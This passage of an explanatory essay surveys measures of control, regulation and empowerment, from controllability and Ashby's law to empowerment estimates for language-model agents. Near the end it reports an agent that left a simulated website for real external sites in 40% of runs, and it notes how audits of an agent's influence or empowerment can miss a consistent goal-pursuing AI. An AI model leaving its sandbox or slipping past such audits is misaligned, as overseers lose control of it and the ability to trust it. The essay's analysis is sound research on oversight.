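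Stabilisability is weaker than controllability because it allows uncontrollable parts that die away on their own. For systems that run in steps, Chen's condition is that every uncontrollable part has an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in magnitude. The identity system fails this condition because the difference between its numbers never changes. If A were diag(0.5, 0.5), the difference would halve at every step, so the whole state could settle at (0, 0) even though the input still could not affect the difference. An observer should not credit the input with the shrinking difference, which resembles the foregone conclusions that Chin and colleagues exclude from their definition of control.

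### Nonlinear and random systems

Nonlinear systems have no equally simple test. A parked car cannot move directly sideways, so a linear approximation around its parked position shows sideways as an uncontrollable direction. But a driver can get the car into a space beside it by turning the wheel and moving back and forth. The mathematical tool for such manoeuvres, the Lie bracket, measures how the result changes when two movements happen in a different order. *Networkcontrology* (2015) explains that the rank condition built from Lie brackets is necessary but not sufficient, and concerns only nearby states. Researchers therefore often study weaker properties such as accessibility, which requires roughly that the reachable states fill some region rather than lying on a line or surface.

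When a system is subject to randomness, an input may no longer determine where the system ends up. For linear systems with multiplicative noise, whose size depends on the state or the input, *Exact Controllability of Discrete-Time Stochastic System with Multiplicative Noise* (2023) proves a rank condition and defines a Gramian from expected values. For more complicated systems, researchers usually have to replace certainty with a probability threshold.

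In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) estimate which outputs prompts can produce from AI systems that generate text or images. The model is the plant (the system being controlled), the user's prompts are the inputs, and the output is a measurable feature of the result, such as its length or formality. They divide the possible values into N bins, ignore any bin with a probability below p, then sample prompts and record which bins turn up. The number of samples needed for confidence 1 − δ is the larger of N and log(δ/N)/log(1 − p). With ten bins, a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough. To estimate what is controllable, they repeat this from many starting prompts and look for the values reachable from all of them. They found that current models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied greatly with the model and the task.

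A high score here would mean that people have power over the AI, not that the AI has power over anything else. The threshold also makes the reachable set an unreliable measure of which outcomes a user can choose. If a model ignored its prompt and picked a formality level at random, every level would turn up often enough to count as reachable, though no user could choose one. Conversely, a level that one unusual prompt produced every time might never appear in the sample. Cheng and colleagues address the first problem by separately requiring "calibration", which means that the output is a direct function of the input.

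### The plant without its controller

Kalman (1963) calls controllability "a property of the couple" of matrices written here as A and B, neither of which describes what chooses the inputs. In *Controllability*, a lecture for engineering students, Anderson notes that controllability "does not address how to get to a specific state". Cheng and colleagues likewise leave aside how a user should choose a prompt.

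For the lamp on the stairs, the plant is the wiring and the input is the position of D. Moving D always switches the lamp on or off, so the lamp is a controllable output, although W is an uncontrollable part of the state. The result is the same for all four devices, because each device is a controller, and the definition of controllability does not refer to the controller.

For the stuck device, whether the lamp is controllable depends on where the analyst draws the plant's boundary. If the plant includes the jammed switch, no input remains, as if B were zero, and the lamp is no longer controllable. The flipper can't observe W. Kalman treats this as a matter of observability, which is whether measurements of a plant's outputs are enough to work out its state. An analyst who checked the switch and the sensors as well as the wiring could separate the stuck device and the flipper from the other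 two. The keeper and the copier would still look identical because their equipment is the same.

A system that can reach a state cannot always stay there. In the doubling system, inputs of 1 and then −1 take the state from (0, 0) to (0, 1). With no further input, it moves to (0, 2). Keeping it at (0, 1) would require an input that subtracted 1 from the second number without changing the first, and no such input exists. The system can reach every state in the plane, but it can stay still only in states where the second number is 0. Holding an outcome at a target, especially despite disturbances, is a separate problem called regulation.

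## Regulation: holding an outcome steady against disturbance

An outcome is regulated if it stays within narrow limits because something counters the disturbances that would otherwise move it. Regulation depends on what a device is actually doing, whereas controllability depends only on what an input could do, so a lamp can be controllable even if nobody ever touches its switch. Measures of regulation address the third of the four questions, whether a system holds an outcome to a target.

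### Blocking the path from disturbance to outcome

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a regulator as something that stands between disturbances and the variables that matter. Ashby imagines testing two heated water baths for a day against similar disturbances, such as draughts or additions of cold water. The first bath's temperature rises and falls, so its record shows when the disturbances came. Ashby would buy the second bath, because its temperature record is nearly flat and doesn't reveal them. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell how hot it is outside.

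A regulator can block disturbances passively or actively. A tortoise's shell reduces the effect of every bite and blow to almost nothing without responding to them. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Ashby counts both as regulation, though most of his theory is about active regulation.

Regulation requires more than hiding the disturbance. The flipper on the stairs also hides it, since its own coin toss prevents anyone from working out W from the lamp, but the lamp still goes on and off as often as before. Ashby requires the range of outcomes to shrink and the remaining range to be the desired one. A bath that stayed at the wrong temperature would meet only the first requirement.

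### The law of requisite variety

Ashby models regulation as a game. The disturbance determines the row of a table. The regulator sees the row and then picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table the regulator can always get outcome *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. It could force *b* or *c* in the same way. A regulator that always played α would get a different outcome in each row.

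No column in this table contains the same outcome twice. In any such table with c columns, one for each of the regulator's moves, a given outcome can appear in at most c rows. If there are r rows, the regulator must therefore allow at least r/c different outcomes, which is the law of requisite variety. The lamp's table has two rows for W and two columns for D, so keeping the lamp in one state requires both positions of D. The stuck device has only one position, so its lamp takes both states.

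Ashby also states the law in terms of entropy:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(action; disturbance)

The last term is the mutual information between the regulator's action and the disturbance. This version shows why having many moves is not enough. The flipper uses both positions of D equally often, but its choice carries no information about W, so the lamp's entropy cannot fall below 1 bit.

One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. Complete regulation would require ten million, so however good his plans are, he gets less than 6% of the information he needs.

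No experiment could refute the law, because it is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. It applies to a real case only if the table describes that case correctly. Ashby concludes, for example, that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man. Even if this is correct, it limits only regulation. A dictator's causal influence has no comparable limit, because an order of a few bits can start a war.

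Regulation can also let someone else choose an outcome. Ashby points out that a person who tells a perfect regulator which outcome to hold has complete control over that outcome despite the disturbances. A keeper with a dial marked "lit" and "dark" would give its user this kind of control over the lamp.

### The value of a bit of information

Some actions narrow the range of outcomes without any information. Smashing the lamp's bulb makes the lamp dark whatever W is. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), prove a bound that allows for such actions:

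entropy reduction with feedback ≤ best entropy reduction without feedback + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the controller's own state, which determines its action. Open-loop control, or control without feedback, acts without information about the current state, as a hand brake does. The bound means that each bit of information about the state can remove at most one further bit of uncertainty from the outcome.

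The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, starts from the uncertainty about the state that remains after the controller's reading, which averages H(X) − I(X; C) bits. The controller applies a single action to all the states that fit the reading, just as an open-loop controller would, so the action can reduce this uncertainty by at most the best open-loop reduction. Someone who does not know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does. Because a reading changes which states are likely, Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop term as the best reduction from any starting distribution, not only the actual one.

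Their worked example is the controlled-NOT gate, a basic component in computing that is mathematically the same as the lamp. X is the state the lamp would have if D stayed at 0, which is W, and its entropy is 1 bit. Setting D to 0 leaves this state alone, and setting D to 1 reverses it. Neither action reduces the entropy, so the best open-loop reduction is 0, and the lamp's entropy can fall by at most the number of bits of information D carries about W.

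| Device | Bits D carries about W | Lowest lamp entropy the bound allows | Actual lamp entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flipper | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The keeper uses 1 bit of information about W to remove 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so it meets the bound exactly. It would still meet the bound exactly with a faulty sensor. If the keeper misread W in one round out of ten, D would carry 0.53 bits of information about W, and the lamp, now dark in a tenth of rounds, would have the remaining 0.47 bits of entropy.

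A controller can also have information and gain nothing from it. Suppose the coin that sets W is biased, so that W = 1 in 90% of rounds. The keeper with the faulty sensor then has 0.21 bits of information about W and keeps the lamp lit in 90% of rounds, but a switch left at 0 would do equally well. The bound is only an upper limit, so measuring how much a system knows about its surroundings does not show how well it regulates them.

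The bound also does not specify a target outcome. A keeper that misread W in every round would still have the full bit of information, and would keep the lamp dark every time. Touchette and Lloyd accept this limit and call the ability to reduce entropy a prerequisite for control but not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions, which can account for an outcome's distance from the target.

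For unstable systems, the open-loop term can be negative. In the doubling system, one of the two numbers doubles at every step, so any uncertainty about it grows by 1 bit per step. No input chosen without observing the system can undo this. A controller therefore needs at least 1 new bit of information per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd make the same kind of calculation for the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation. In their simulation, they switched on a feedback controller at step 50, and it held the system close to a value of about 0.74. When they switched it off at step 150, the irregular swings returned at once.

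### Why good control removes correlation

An obvious way to look for a system's influence is to check whether its actions correlate with the outcome. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that this can fail completely for feedback controllers. His simplest simulation has a variable equal to the controller's output plus a slowly varying random disturbance. The controller senses only the variable. It keeps adjusting its output, at a rate proportional to the gap between the variable and a target of 0. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

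| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | −0.999 |

The output and the disturbance are the only two direct causes of the variable, yet neither has a detectable correlation with it. (Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations.) The output and the disturbance have no direct connection, but they are almost perfectly negatively correlated because the output cancels the disturbance as it arrives. As a result, the variable moves only about a 23rd as much as the disturbance.

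Many methods for inferring causes from data assume "faithfulness", roughly that a causal link will produce a correlation. The usual defence is that the correlation would vanish only if two effects cancelled exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by coincidence. Kennaway replies that a controller produces this cancellation because its function is to counteract disturbances. The cancellation persists when the controller's settings change, and collecting more data does not reveal the missing correlation. Measuring part of the disturbance helps little. When he left only a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the sum of the output and the measured disturbance had a correlation of only 0.13 with the controlled variable.

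The keeper is the extreme case, because its switch determines the lamp's state but shares no information with it. Recording W as well does not help, because knowing W fixes the keeper's position and leaves no variation to learn from. A measure of influence estimated from records that include W would therefore give 1 bit to the flipper, which tosses a coin, and 0 bits to the keeper, which keeps the lamp lit.

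Touchette and Lloyd prove that in systems like the lamp, where every action changes the entropy by the same amount, a feedback controller gets the full benefit of its information if and only if its action and the outcome share no information afterwards. Estimating influence from observation can therefore miss the best controllers. An auditor who searched an AI system's trading records for actions that correlated with a share price could overlook a system that was holding the price steady. But the auditor could not treat a score of 0 as a sign of control, since the stuck device also scores 0.

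Intervening on the action solves this problem for the lamp, because forcing the keeper's switch to the other position puts the lamp out. Seitzer and colleagues use the same idea when they calculate influence from random actions instead of the robot's own policy. Intervening on the outcome is harder. Kennaway points out that an experimenter who tries to set a controlled variable must either overpower the controller, which then no longer behaves normally, or just add another disturbance for it to cancel.

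### Powers's test for the controlled variable

That second possibility can itself reveal a controller. William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that psychologists had misunderstood behaviour by treating it as a response to stimuli, when much of it serves to keep what an animal senses close to some internal reference value. To find out which variable a system is controlling, he devised a procedure that Kennaway calls the Test for the Controlled Variable. With a final check added, it has four steps:

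1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Apply a disturbance that ought to change this variable, and work out how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Compare the actual change with the prediction. If the variable moves much less than expected, something may be opposing the disturbance.
4. Look for an action that changes in the opposite direction to the disturbance's effect, and block it. If the variable now moves as predicted, that action was keeping it steady.

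Kennaway describes the disturbance, the comparison and the search for an opposing action. Blocking that action tests whether it kept the outcome steady or only happened at the same time.

In an example from Powers, an animal must press a lever ten times for each food pellet. It presses 20 times a minute, so it gets two pellets a minute. The experimenter guesses that the animal controls its rate of food, and starts adding one free pellet a minute. If the animal kept pressing at the same rate, it would now get three. Powers's equations predict that it will instead cut its pressing to ten a minute and still get two, and that with two free pellets a minute it will stop pressing. He reports that observations match the prediction that pressing stops. To block the action, the experimenter could disconnect the lever and have a machine deliver two pellets a minute. Adding one free pellet a minute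 would then raise the total to three.

In the stairs example, the experimenter guesses that the keeper controls the lamp. Reversing W would turn the lamp off if D stayed where it was, but the lamp stays lit because D moves too. If the experimenter clamps D, the lamp changes whenever W does. The stuck device fails at the third step because reversing W reverses its lamp. The flipper's lamp is lit half the time regardless of W, so an experimenter who looked only at averages might suspect a controller. Watching individual rounds removes that suspicion, because the lamp never stays in one state for long.

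Kennaway warns that the disturbance used in the test must be slow and small enough for the controller to handle, or the experimenter will not see its ability to control. The experimenter's first guess about which variable is controlled can also be slightly wrong. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature at its own sensor rather than throughout the room, so a candle placed next to it makes it turn the heating down, and the rest of the room gets colder.

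Passing the test also reveals little about a controller's inner workings. Powers gives the example of a bird with eyes fixed in its head, which turns its head to follow a moving insect. The head's movements match the insect's precisely, but this follows from geometry rather than from a law of the bird's nervous system, since any mechanism that kept the insect's image in place would have to turn the head by the same angle. Similarly, the stairs' wiring means that any device that keeps the lamp lit must follow the rule "set D opposite to W". Observing the rule therefore reveals little about how the device works, and nothing about why it keeps the lamp lit.

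### A marble in a bowl

A marble at the bottom of a bowl resists disturbance without sensing anything. When someone nudges it, it moves less than it would on a flat table and then rolls back. It therefore passes the third step of the test, and an observer could take the bottom of the bowl for its target.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound has separate terms for open-loop entropy reduction and for information. Suppose the marble starts in one of eight equally likely places, so its position has 3 bits of entropy. It always ends at the bottom, so its final position has zero entropy. The bowl sends many starting points to one end point, which Touchette and Lloyd note requires no information. The whole 3-bit reduction therefore falls under the open-loop term, and the information term is 0. The keeper's 1-bit reduction falls entirely under the information term.

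This answer depends on how the analyst divides up the system. The force that pushes the marble back varies with the marble's position, so an analyst could call that force the controller's action and credit it with a lot of information. The blocking step gives a reason not to, because the force is not a separate action that can be blocked. An experimenter can clamp the keeper's switch without changing the lamp, the wiring or W, but can't hold the restoring force constant without changing the bowl, the marble or gravity.

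Kennaway excludes passive systems in two other ways. He reserves the term "control system" for devices that draw on a source of energy, so a nail that stops something from moving does not count. He also observes that a marble under a steady push comes to rest a little away from the bottom, whereas the controller in his first simulation brings its variable all the way back to the target. The second difference is less reliable, because another of his controllers also leaves a small error under a constant disturbance.

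*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition, as does a tree that grows back after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite does not, because it stays in its new orbit when pushed off course. For Flint, the difference between a ball alone and a ball with a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom is one of degree. If someone put a barrier on the slope, the robot would lift the ball over it, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance.

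Flint also proposes asking whether a tiny change to the system could give it a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the ball uphill, but no comparably small change to a valley would make a ball roll somewhere else. This test distinguishes the robot from a ball rolling into a valley, but a thermostat with a jammed dial could fail it while still regulating the room's temperature.

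### A copier that keeps the lamp dark

The copier is a more serious false positive, because it does sense and act. An experimenter who guesses that the copier controls the lamp can test this by reversing W. The lamp should light up, but it stays dark because the copier moves D to match. If the experimenter clamps D, the lamp lights up when W changes. The copier therefore passes every step of Powers's test, with "dark" as its apparent target, even though the dark lamp is only a side effect. It also uses 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy from the lamp. The controller in Touchette and Lloyd's example is the copier, since it copies the state it reads and so always produces 0.

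The copier does control whether the switches match. Ashby remarks that making one variable copy another is the same as holding the difference between them at zero. Any disturbance that arrives through W would disrupt both the match and the darkness, and the copier cancels both effects with the same movement.

Powers describes a human version of this problem. A pilot who keeps the artificial horizon centred also keeps the aircraft level, but the pilot directly controls the appearance of the display. Keeping the aircraft level is a side effect, although it is the instrument designer's purpose. The natural way to tell which variable is controlled is to find a disturbance that affects only one of them. If the instrument developed a fault, a pilot who cared only about the display would keep it centred while the aircraft tilted.

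This remedy works less well for the lamp on the stairs. Suppose a loose wire reversed the lamp without affecting either switch. The copier would do nothing, which would show that it was not trying to keep the lamp off. But the keeper would also do nothing, because it reads W and does not sense the lamp. Kennaway warns against building controllers like this, since they cannot oppose disturbances they do not sense. To tell the keeper from the copier, we would need to make a lasting change to the wiring and let both devices learn again.

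Flint's definition faces the same difficulty. With the copier installed, the stairs end up dark from either position of W and go dark again after someone flips W, but a one-line change to the copier's program would make them end up lit instead. The definition correctly identifies a tendency towards darkness, but it cannot establish whether the copier acts in order to keep the stairs dark. Flint deliberately leaves open whether optimisation requires intentions. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation, distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the changes. The copier is also trying in this sense, but it is trying to match the switches.

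## Empowerment: how many futures an agent's actions can select

Empowerment is the largest number of bits that an agent's actions can transmit to its future states. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight different futures has 3 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions change nothing it can sense has none. Controllability is a yes-or-no property with a simple test only for linear systems, whereas empowerment is a number that can be defined for any system whose responses have known probabilities.

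Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced the idea as a universal "measure of control". They wanted a single quantity that any animal or robot would do well to increase. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Strategy in the board game Othello advanced when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues measured how much information an agent could send to its own sensors through its choice of actions. Counting the available actions would be too crude, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. They write "control or influence" as if the two were the same, so we can't tell from the phrase "measure of control" which of them empowerment measures.

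### Actions as messages

In information theory, a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent. Its capacity is the most mutual information that any way of choosing the sent signals can produce. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it senses later:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the sensor reading after the last action, and p(a) is a distribution over action sequences. To compute empowerment, the analyst needs a list of actions, a number of steps, a choice of what counts as the sensor, and a model of how the world responds.

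For a single step, empowerment is almost the same as the causal action influence of Seitzer and colleagues. They draw actions uniformly, while empowerment uses whichever distribution gives the most bits, so the analyst doesn't have to choose how to weight each action.

Mutual information is symmetric, but Klyubin and colleagues argue that capacity is causal because they set the actions freely when calculating it. They imagine an agent with "free will" and cut every link from what it senses to what it does, which amounts to intervening on its actions.

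Only effects that reach the agent's sensors count toward its empowerment. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the sensor registers only the page, and as two if it also registers the hands. An analyst who cares about effects the agent cannot perceive can use the full state of the world instead of the sensor readings. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) allows this option for simulators.

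### Calculating the capacity

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one outcome, so empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. For example, suppose a walker in a long corridor can step left, step right or stay put. Two moves make nine sequences but only five end positions, so the walker has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It reaches this maximum by making all five positions equally likely. Choosing all nine sequences equally often would give only 2.20 bits, because three of them end where the walker started and just one ends at each of the two farthest positions. If the walker starts against an end wall, it can reach only three positions and has 1.58 bits.

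An agent's empowerment can depend on how many steps are counted. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent takes two actions, each 0 or 1, and then observes whether they differed. Together the actions carry 1 bit of information about the observation, although neither carries any alone. The lamp on the stairs works the same way, except that someone else takes the first action.

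Noise makes outcomes overlap, so counting them no longer works. Take the device that can only smash the lamp's bulb. If it leaves the bulb alone, with the switch at 0, the lamp is lit half the time. If it smashes the bulb, the lamp is dark. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly improving a guess at the best distribution of actions:

1. Give each action a probability of ½. The lamp is then lit a quarter of the time.
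2. For each action, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outcomes and this average. It is 0.42 bits for smashing the bulb and 0.21 for leaving it alone. The mean of the two, 0.31 bits, is the mutual information for this guess.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 raised to the power of its divergence, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Smashing rises to 0.54, and the mutual information to 0.317.
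4. Repeat until the divergences are equal. Smashing then has a probability of 0.6, and both divergences are 0.32 bits, which is the device's empowerment.

The bulb-smasher and the keeper both scored ½ when measured by distance from a default. The bulb-smasher's empowerment is 0.32 bits, while a device that can make the lamp either lit or dark has 1 bit. Empowerment therefore partly answers the objection that measures of influence score wrecking something as highly as directing it.

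The algorithm is practical for small systems. For larger ones, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend estimating a lower bound. They also warn that when actions and outcomes vary continuously, the number of bits can be infinite unless the analyst assumes some noise or a limit to the sensor's resolution.

### The link to the Gramian

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the capacity has a formula. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, also use it to approximate nonlinear systems. In bits, it is

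E = max over Σ of ½ log₂( det(C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N) / det N ), with trace Σ ≤ P

Σ is the covariance of the inputs, which measures how much they vary and how they vary together. P limits the inputs' average effort, N is the covariance of the sensor noise, and C picks out the part of the state that the agent senses. F is the sensitivity matrix, which measures how much a small change in each input changes each part of the final state.

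For a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the columns of F are Aᵗ⁻¹B, …, AB and B. These are the columns in Kalman's rank condition, and F Fᵀ is the controllability Gramian. The best way to choose inputs, which engineers call water-filling, is to put power first into the directions in which the state responds most strongly, and to use weaker directions only if the limit on total input power is high enough.

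Suppose that the agent senses the whole state, the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the agent has two steps. The three systems from the discussion of controllability then have these values:

| A | Controllable? | Bits with an effort budget of 1 | Bits with an effort budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No | 1.16 | 4.32 |
| diag(1, 1.01) | Yes | 1.16 | 4.33 |
| diag(1, 2) | Yes | 1.49 | 5.74 |

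The identity system fails the controllability test but scores almost the same as the 1% system, which passes. In both, the best inputs only move the two numbers together, and with the larger budget the agent can select about 20 distinguishable positions along one line. A high score shows that an agent can choose among many futures, but not that those futures differ in any particular respect. If the sensor registered only the difference between the two numbers, the identity system would score 0 bits.

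### Fixed plans and feedback

The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent picks a whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out whatever happens. This underestimates the empowerment of an agent that can correct its errors. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, illustrate the problem with a robot facing a narrow, windy bridge, with deadly water on either side and open ground beyond. A robot that couldn't react to the wind would often fall in, so open-loop empowerment dips on the bridge, and a robot that always moved towards higher open-loop empowerment would never cross. With feedback, the robot can correct its position after each gust, so its empowerment rises steadily towards the far side.

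Their "process empowerment" is

E = max over policies of I(final state; observed states and actions along the way | starting state)

Process empowerment equals the open-loop version when nothing is random, and in the bridge example the gap between them grows with the wind. But the observed states are part of the message, so, as Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge, the score also includes the influence of noise. This can badly mislead in the lamp example. If the stuck device has a working sensor for W and the calculation starts before the coin toss, process empowerment is 1 bit, because W determines the lamp's state, even though the device has no choice. Tiomkin and colleagues mention a variant that leaves out the part due to the observed states, which would give the stuck device 0, but they use the version that includes it because a modified Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can solve it. *Intrinsic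 Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) treats it as crucial that empowerment count only the variety an agent's control generates, and not variety from the system's own randomness.

Another approach avoids the problem by treating whole policies as the messages. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) defines closed-loop empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a collection of policies to outcomes. On the stairs, "copy W" always leaves the lamp dark and "oppose W" always leaves it lit, so a device that can follow either policy has 1 bit of empowerment before anyone tosses the coin. A device that can't see W has 0 bits, because the lamp ends up lit half the time under every policy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from an older closed-loop version by Capdepuy, which uses directed information, a directional variant of mutual information.

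### What an agent could do and what it does

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out that an agent can have high empowerment without changing anything. The action distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate the score. Tiomkin and colleagues note that the agent never carries out the action sequences considered in the calculation. An agent built to increase its empowerment moves to whichever nearby state has the highest score. When W is known, the best distribution for the lamp is a fair coin toss for D. The flipper chooses D in exactly this way, and it cannot hold the lamp in any state.

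*Effective* empowerment is the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour produces, rather than the maximum possible. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) uses this term for the realised influence of a particular set of policies, and calls the most that any such set could achieve "potential" empowerment.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, calculated from how the world actually responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about it. A user who does not know that a machine has an off switch has less subjective than objective empowerment. Ideally, they would measure "true" empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but they have no working definition of it. Preferences matter because they narrow the agent's choices. In an example they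 take from Polani, a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could send it anywhere but will only shoot.

Their own calculation uses an agent in a simple maze, which can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and either side traps the agent permanently. Before the agent looks at the cue, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. Looking at the cue is the other, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. In the trap it has 0 bits. After it looks at the cue, all three actions have different results, and it has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Seeing W helps a device on the stairs in the same way.

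Wilson and colleagues interpret these scores as low, intermediate and high agency, and suggest governing AI systems accordingly, with physical restraints at 0 bits and attempts to shape preferences at the maximum. The maze does not support this interpretation, because the same agent gets all three scores at different points. The score therefore describes the agent's situation more than its character. The score also depends on the choice of sensor. In a standard software version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, the agent's empowerment is already at its maximum before it looks at the cue. Takahashi and Hayashi are more careful, treating empowerment as a property of the connection between agent and environment and saying that it is not meant to score a particular controller.

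### The lamp's scores

For the lamp, the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about W and the switch:

| Version, in bits | Stuck | Flipper | Keeper | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions of D allowed, W known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both positions of D allowed, W unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the positions and information each device has | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective empowerment, W known | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

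If the analyst allows both positions, only the wiring matters, and every device has 1 bit of empowerment when W is known and 0 otherwise. Limiting each device to its own switch and sensors separates the keeper and the copier from the other two. This correctly identifies which devices could bring about whichever state someone chose.

This answer depends on correctly identifying who is choosing. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses two test cases to catch such errors. A system with only one action has 0 bits of empowerment at any horizon. A system that follows an outside schedule gets 1 bit if the analyst mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice, and 0 if the analyst treats the schedule as part of the environment. The stuck device would likewise seem to have 1 bit if someone mistook W for its action.

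Empowerment also differs from regulation, because a regulator uses its variety of actions to make the outcome vary less, while empowerment measures how much the agent could make it vary. The keeper always keeps the lamp lit, so the lamp's state has no entropy. The keeper still has 1 bit of empowerment because it could make the lamp dark, though it never does. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) relates empowerment to Ashby's law of requisite variety for regulators, and both concern the variety available to an agent.

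Effective empowerment gives the flipper the full bit and the keeper 0, which reverses the useful ranking. Any estimate of influence from records that include W does the same. Researchers who apply empowerment to AI systems usually estimate effective empowerment because they can observe a system's behaviour more easily than everything it might have done.

### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026; first posted September 2025) presents EELMA, a method meant to measure how capable an AI agent is without a test for every goal it might have. EELMA uses records of the agent's observations, its actions and what it observed at a randomly chosen later moment. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. Neural networks then learn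 to distinguish the real later observation from decoys, first using only the current observation and then using the agent's action as well. The average gain from knowing the action estimates the agent's effective empowerment.

The researchers tested EELMA on a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Across such changes, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward.

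Four models were then tested on WebArena, a benchmark made of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, empowerment and average reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94, but each of these figures is based on only four models. Over the pooled results, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer service with software tools, the pooled correlation for empowerment was 0.71.

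High empowerment did not go with success in three cases:

- **Shopping sites.** Empowerment was high but had no clear relation to reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could get around the sites well enough and that reasoning about prices held them back.
- **Reddit.** The model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as better models. In 40% of its runs it had left the simulated site for external websites, including the real Reddit.
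- **Retail customer service.** Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. They made up invalid commands, which produced a wide range of error messages. None of the models passed more than 7% of the tasks.

These results follow from the definition, because actions that each trigger a different error message carry as much information about the future as actions that each complete a different order. Qwen's excursions are more interesting because they had real influence outside the test, and an evaluation that measured only task success would have recorded them as failures.

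The lamp keeper's effective empowerment is 0 because the keeper always does the same thing in the same situation. An agent that pursued a single goal with complete consistency could also score close to 0, however capable it was, so a low score should not reassure an auditor looking for such an agent. Song and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because their agents had many different goals. An agent could therefore respond to the same page in different ways, which probably explains why capable agents scored well.

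EELMA may be more useful for finding moments when an agent gains access to something. In a modified shopping administration site, agents had to find a hidden username and password before they could start work. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts averaged −0.094 bits, a negative value caused by the approximation. The difference was statistically significant for the password but not for the username. EELMA thus picked out an important gain in access that nobody had labelled in advance. It could not show whether the agent valued that access for its own sake, and the tasks here required it.

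### When one person's gain is another's loss

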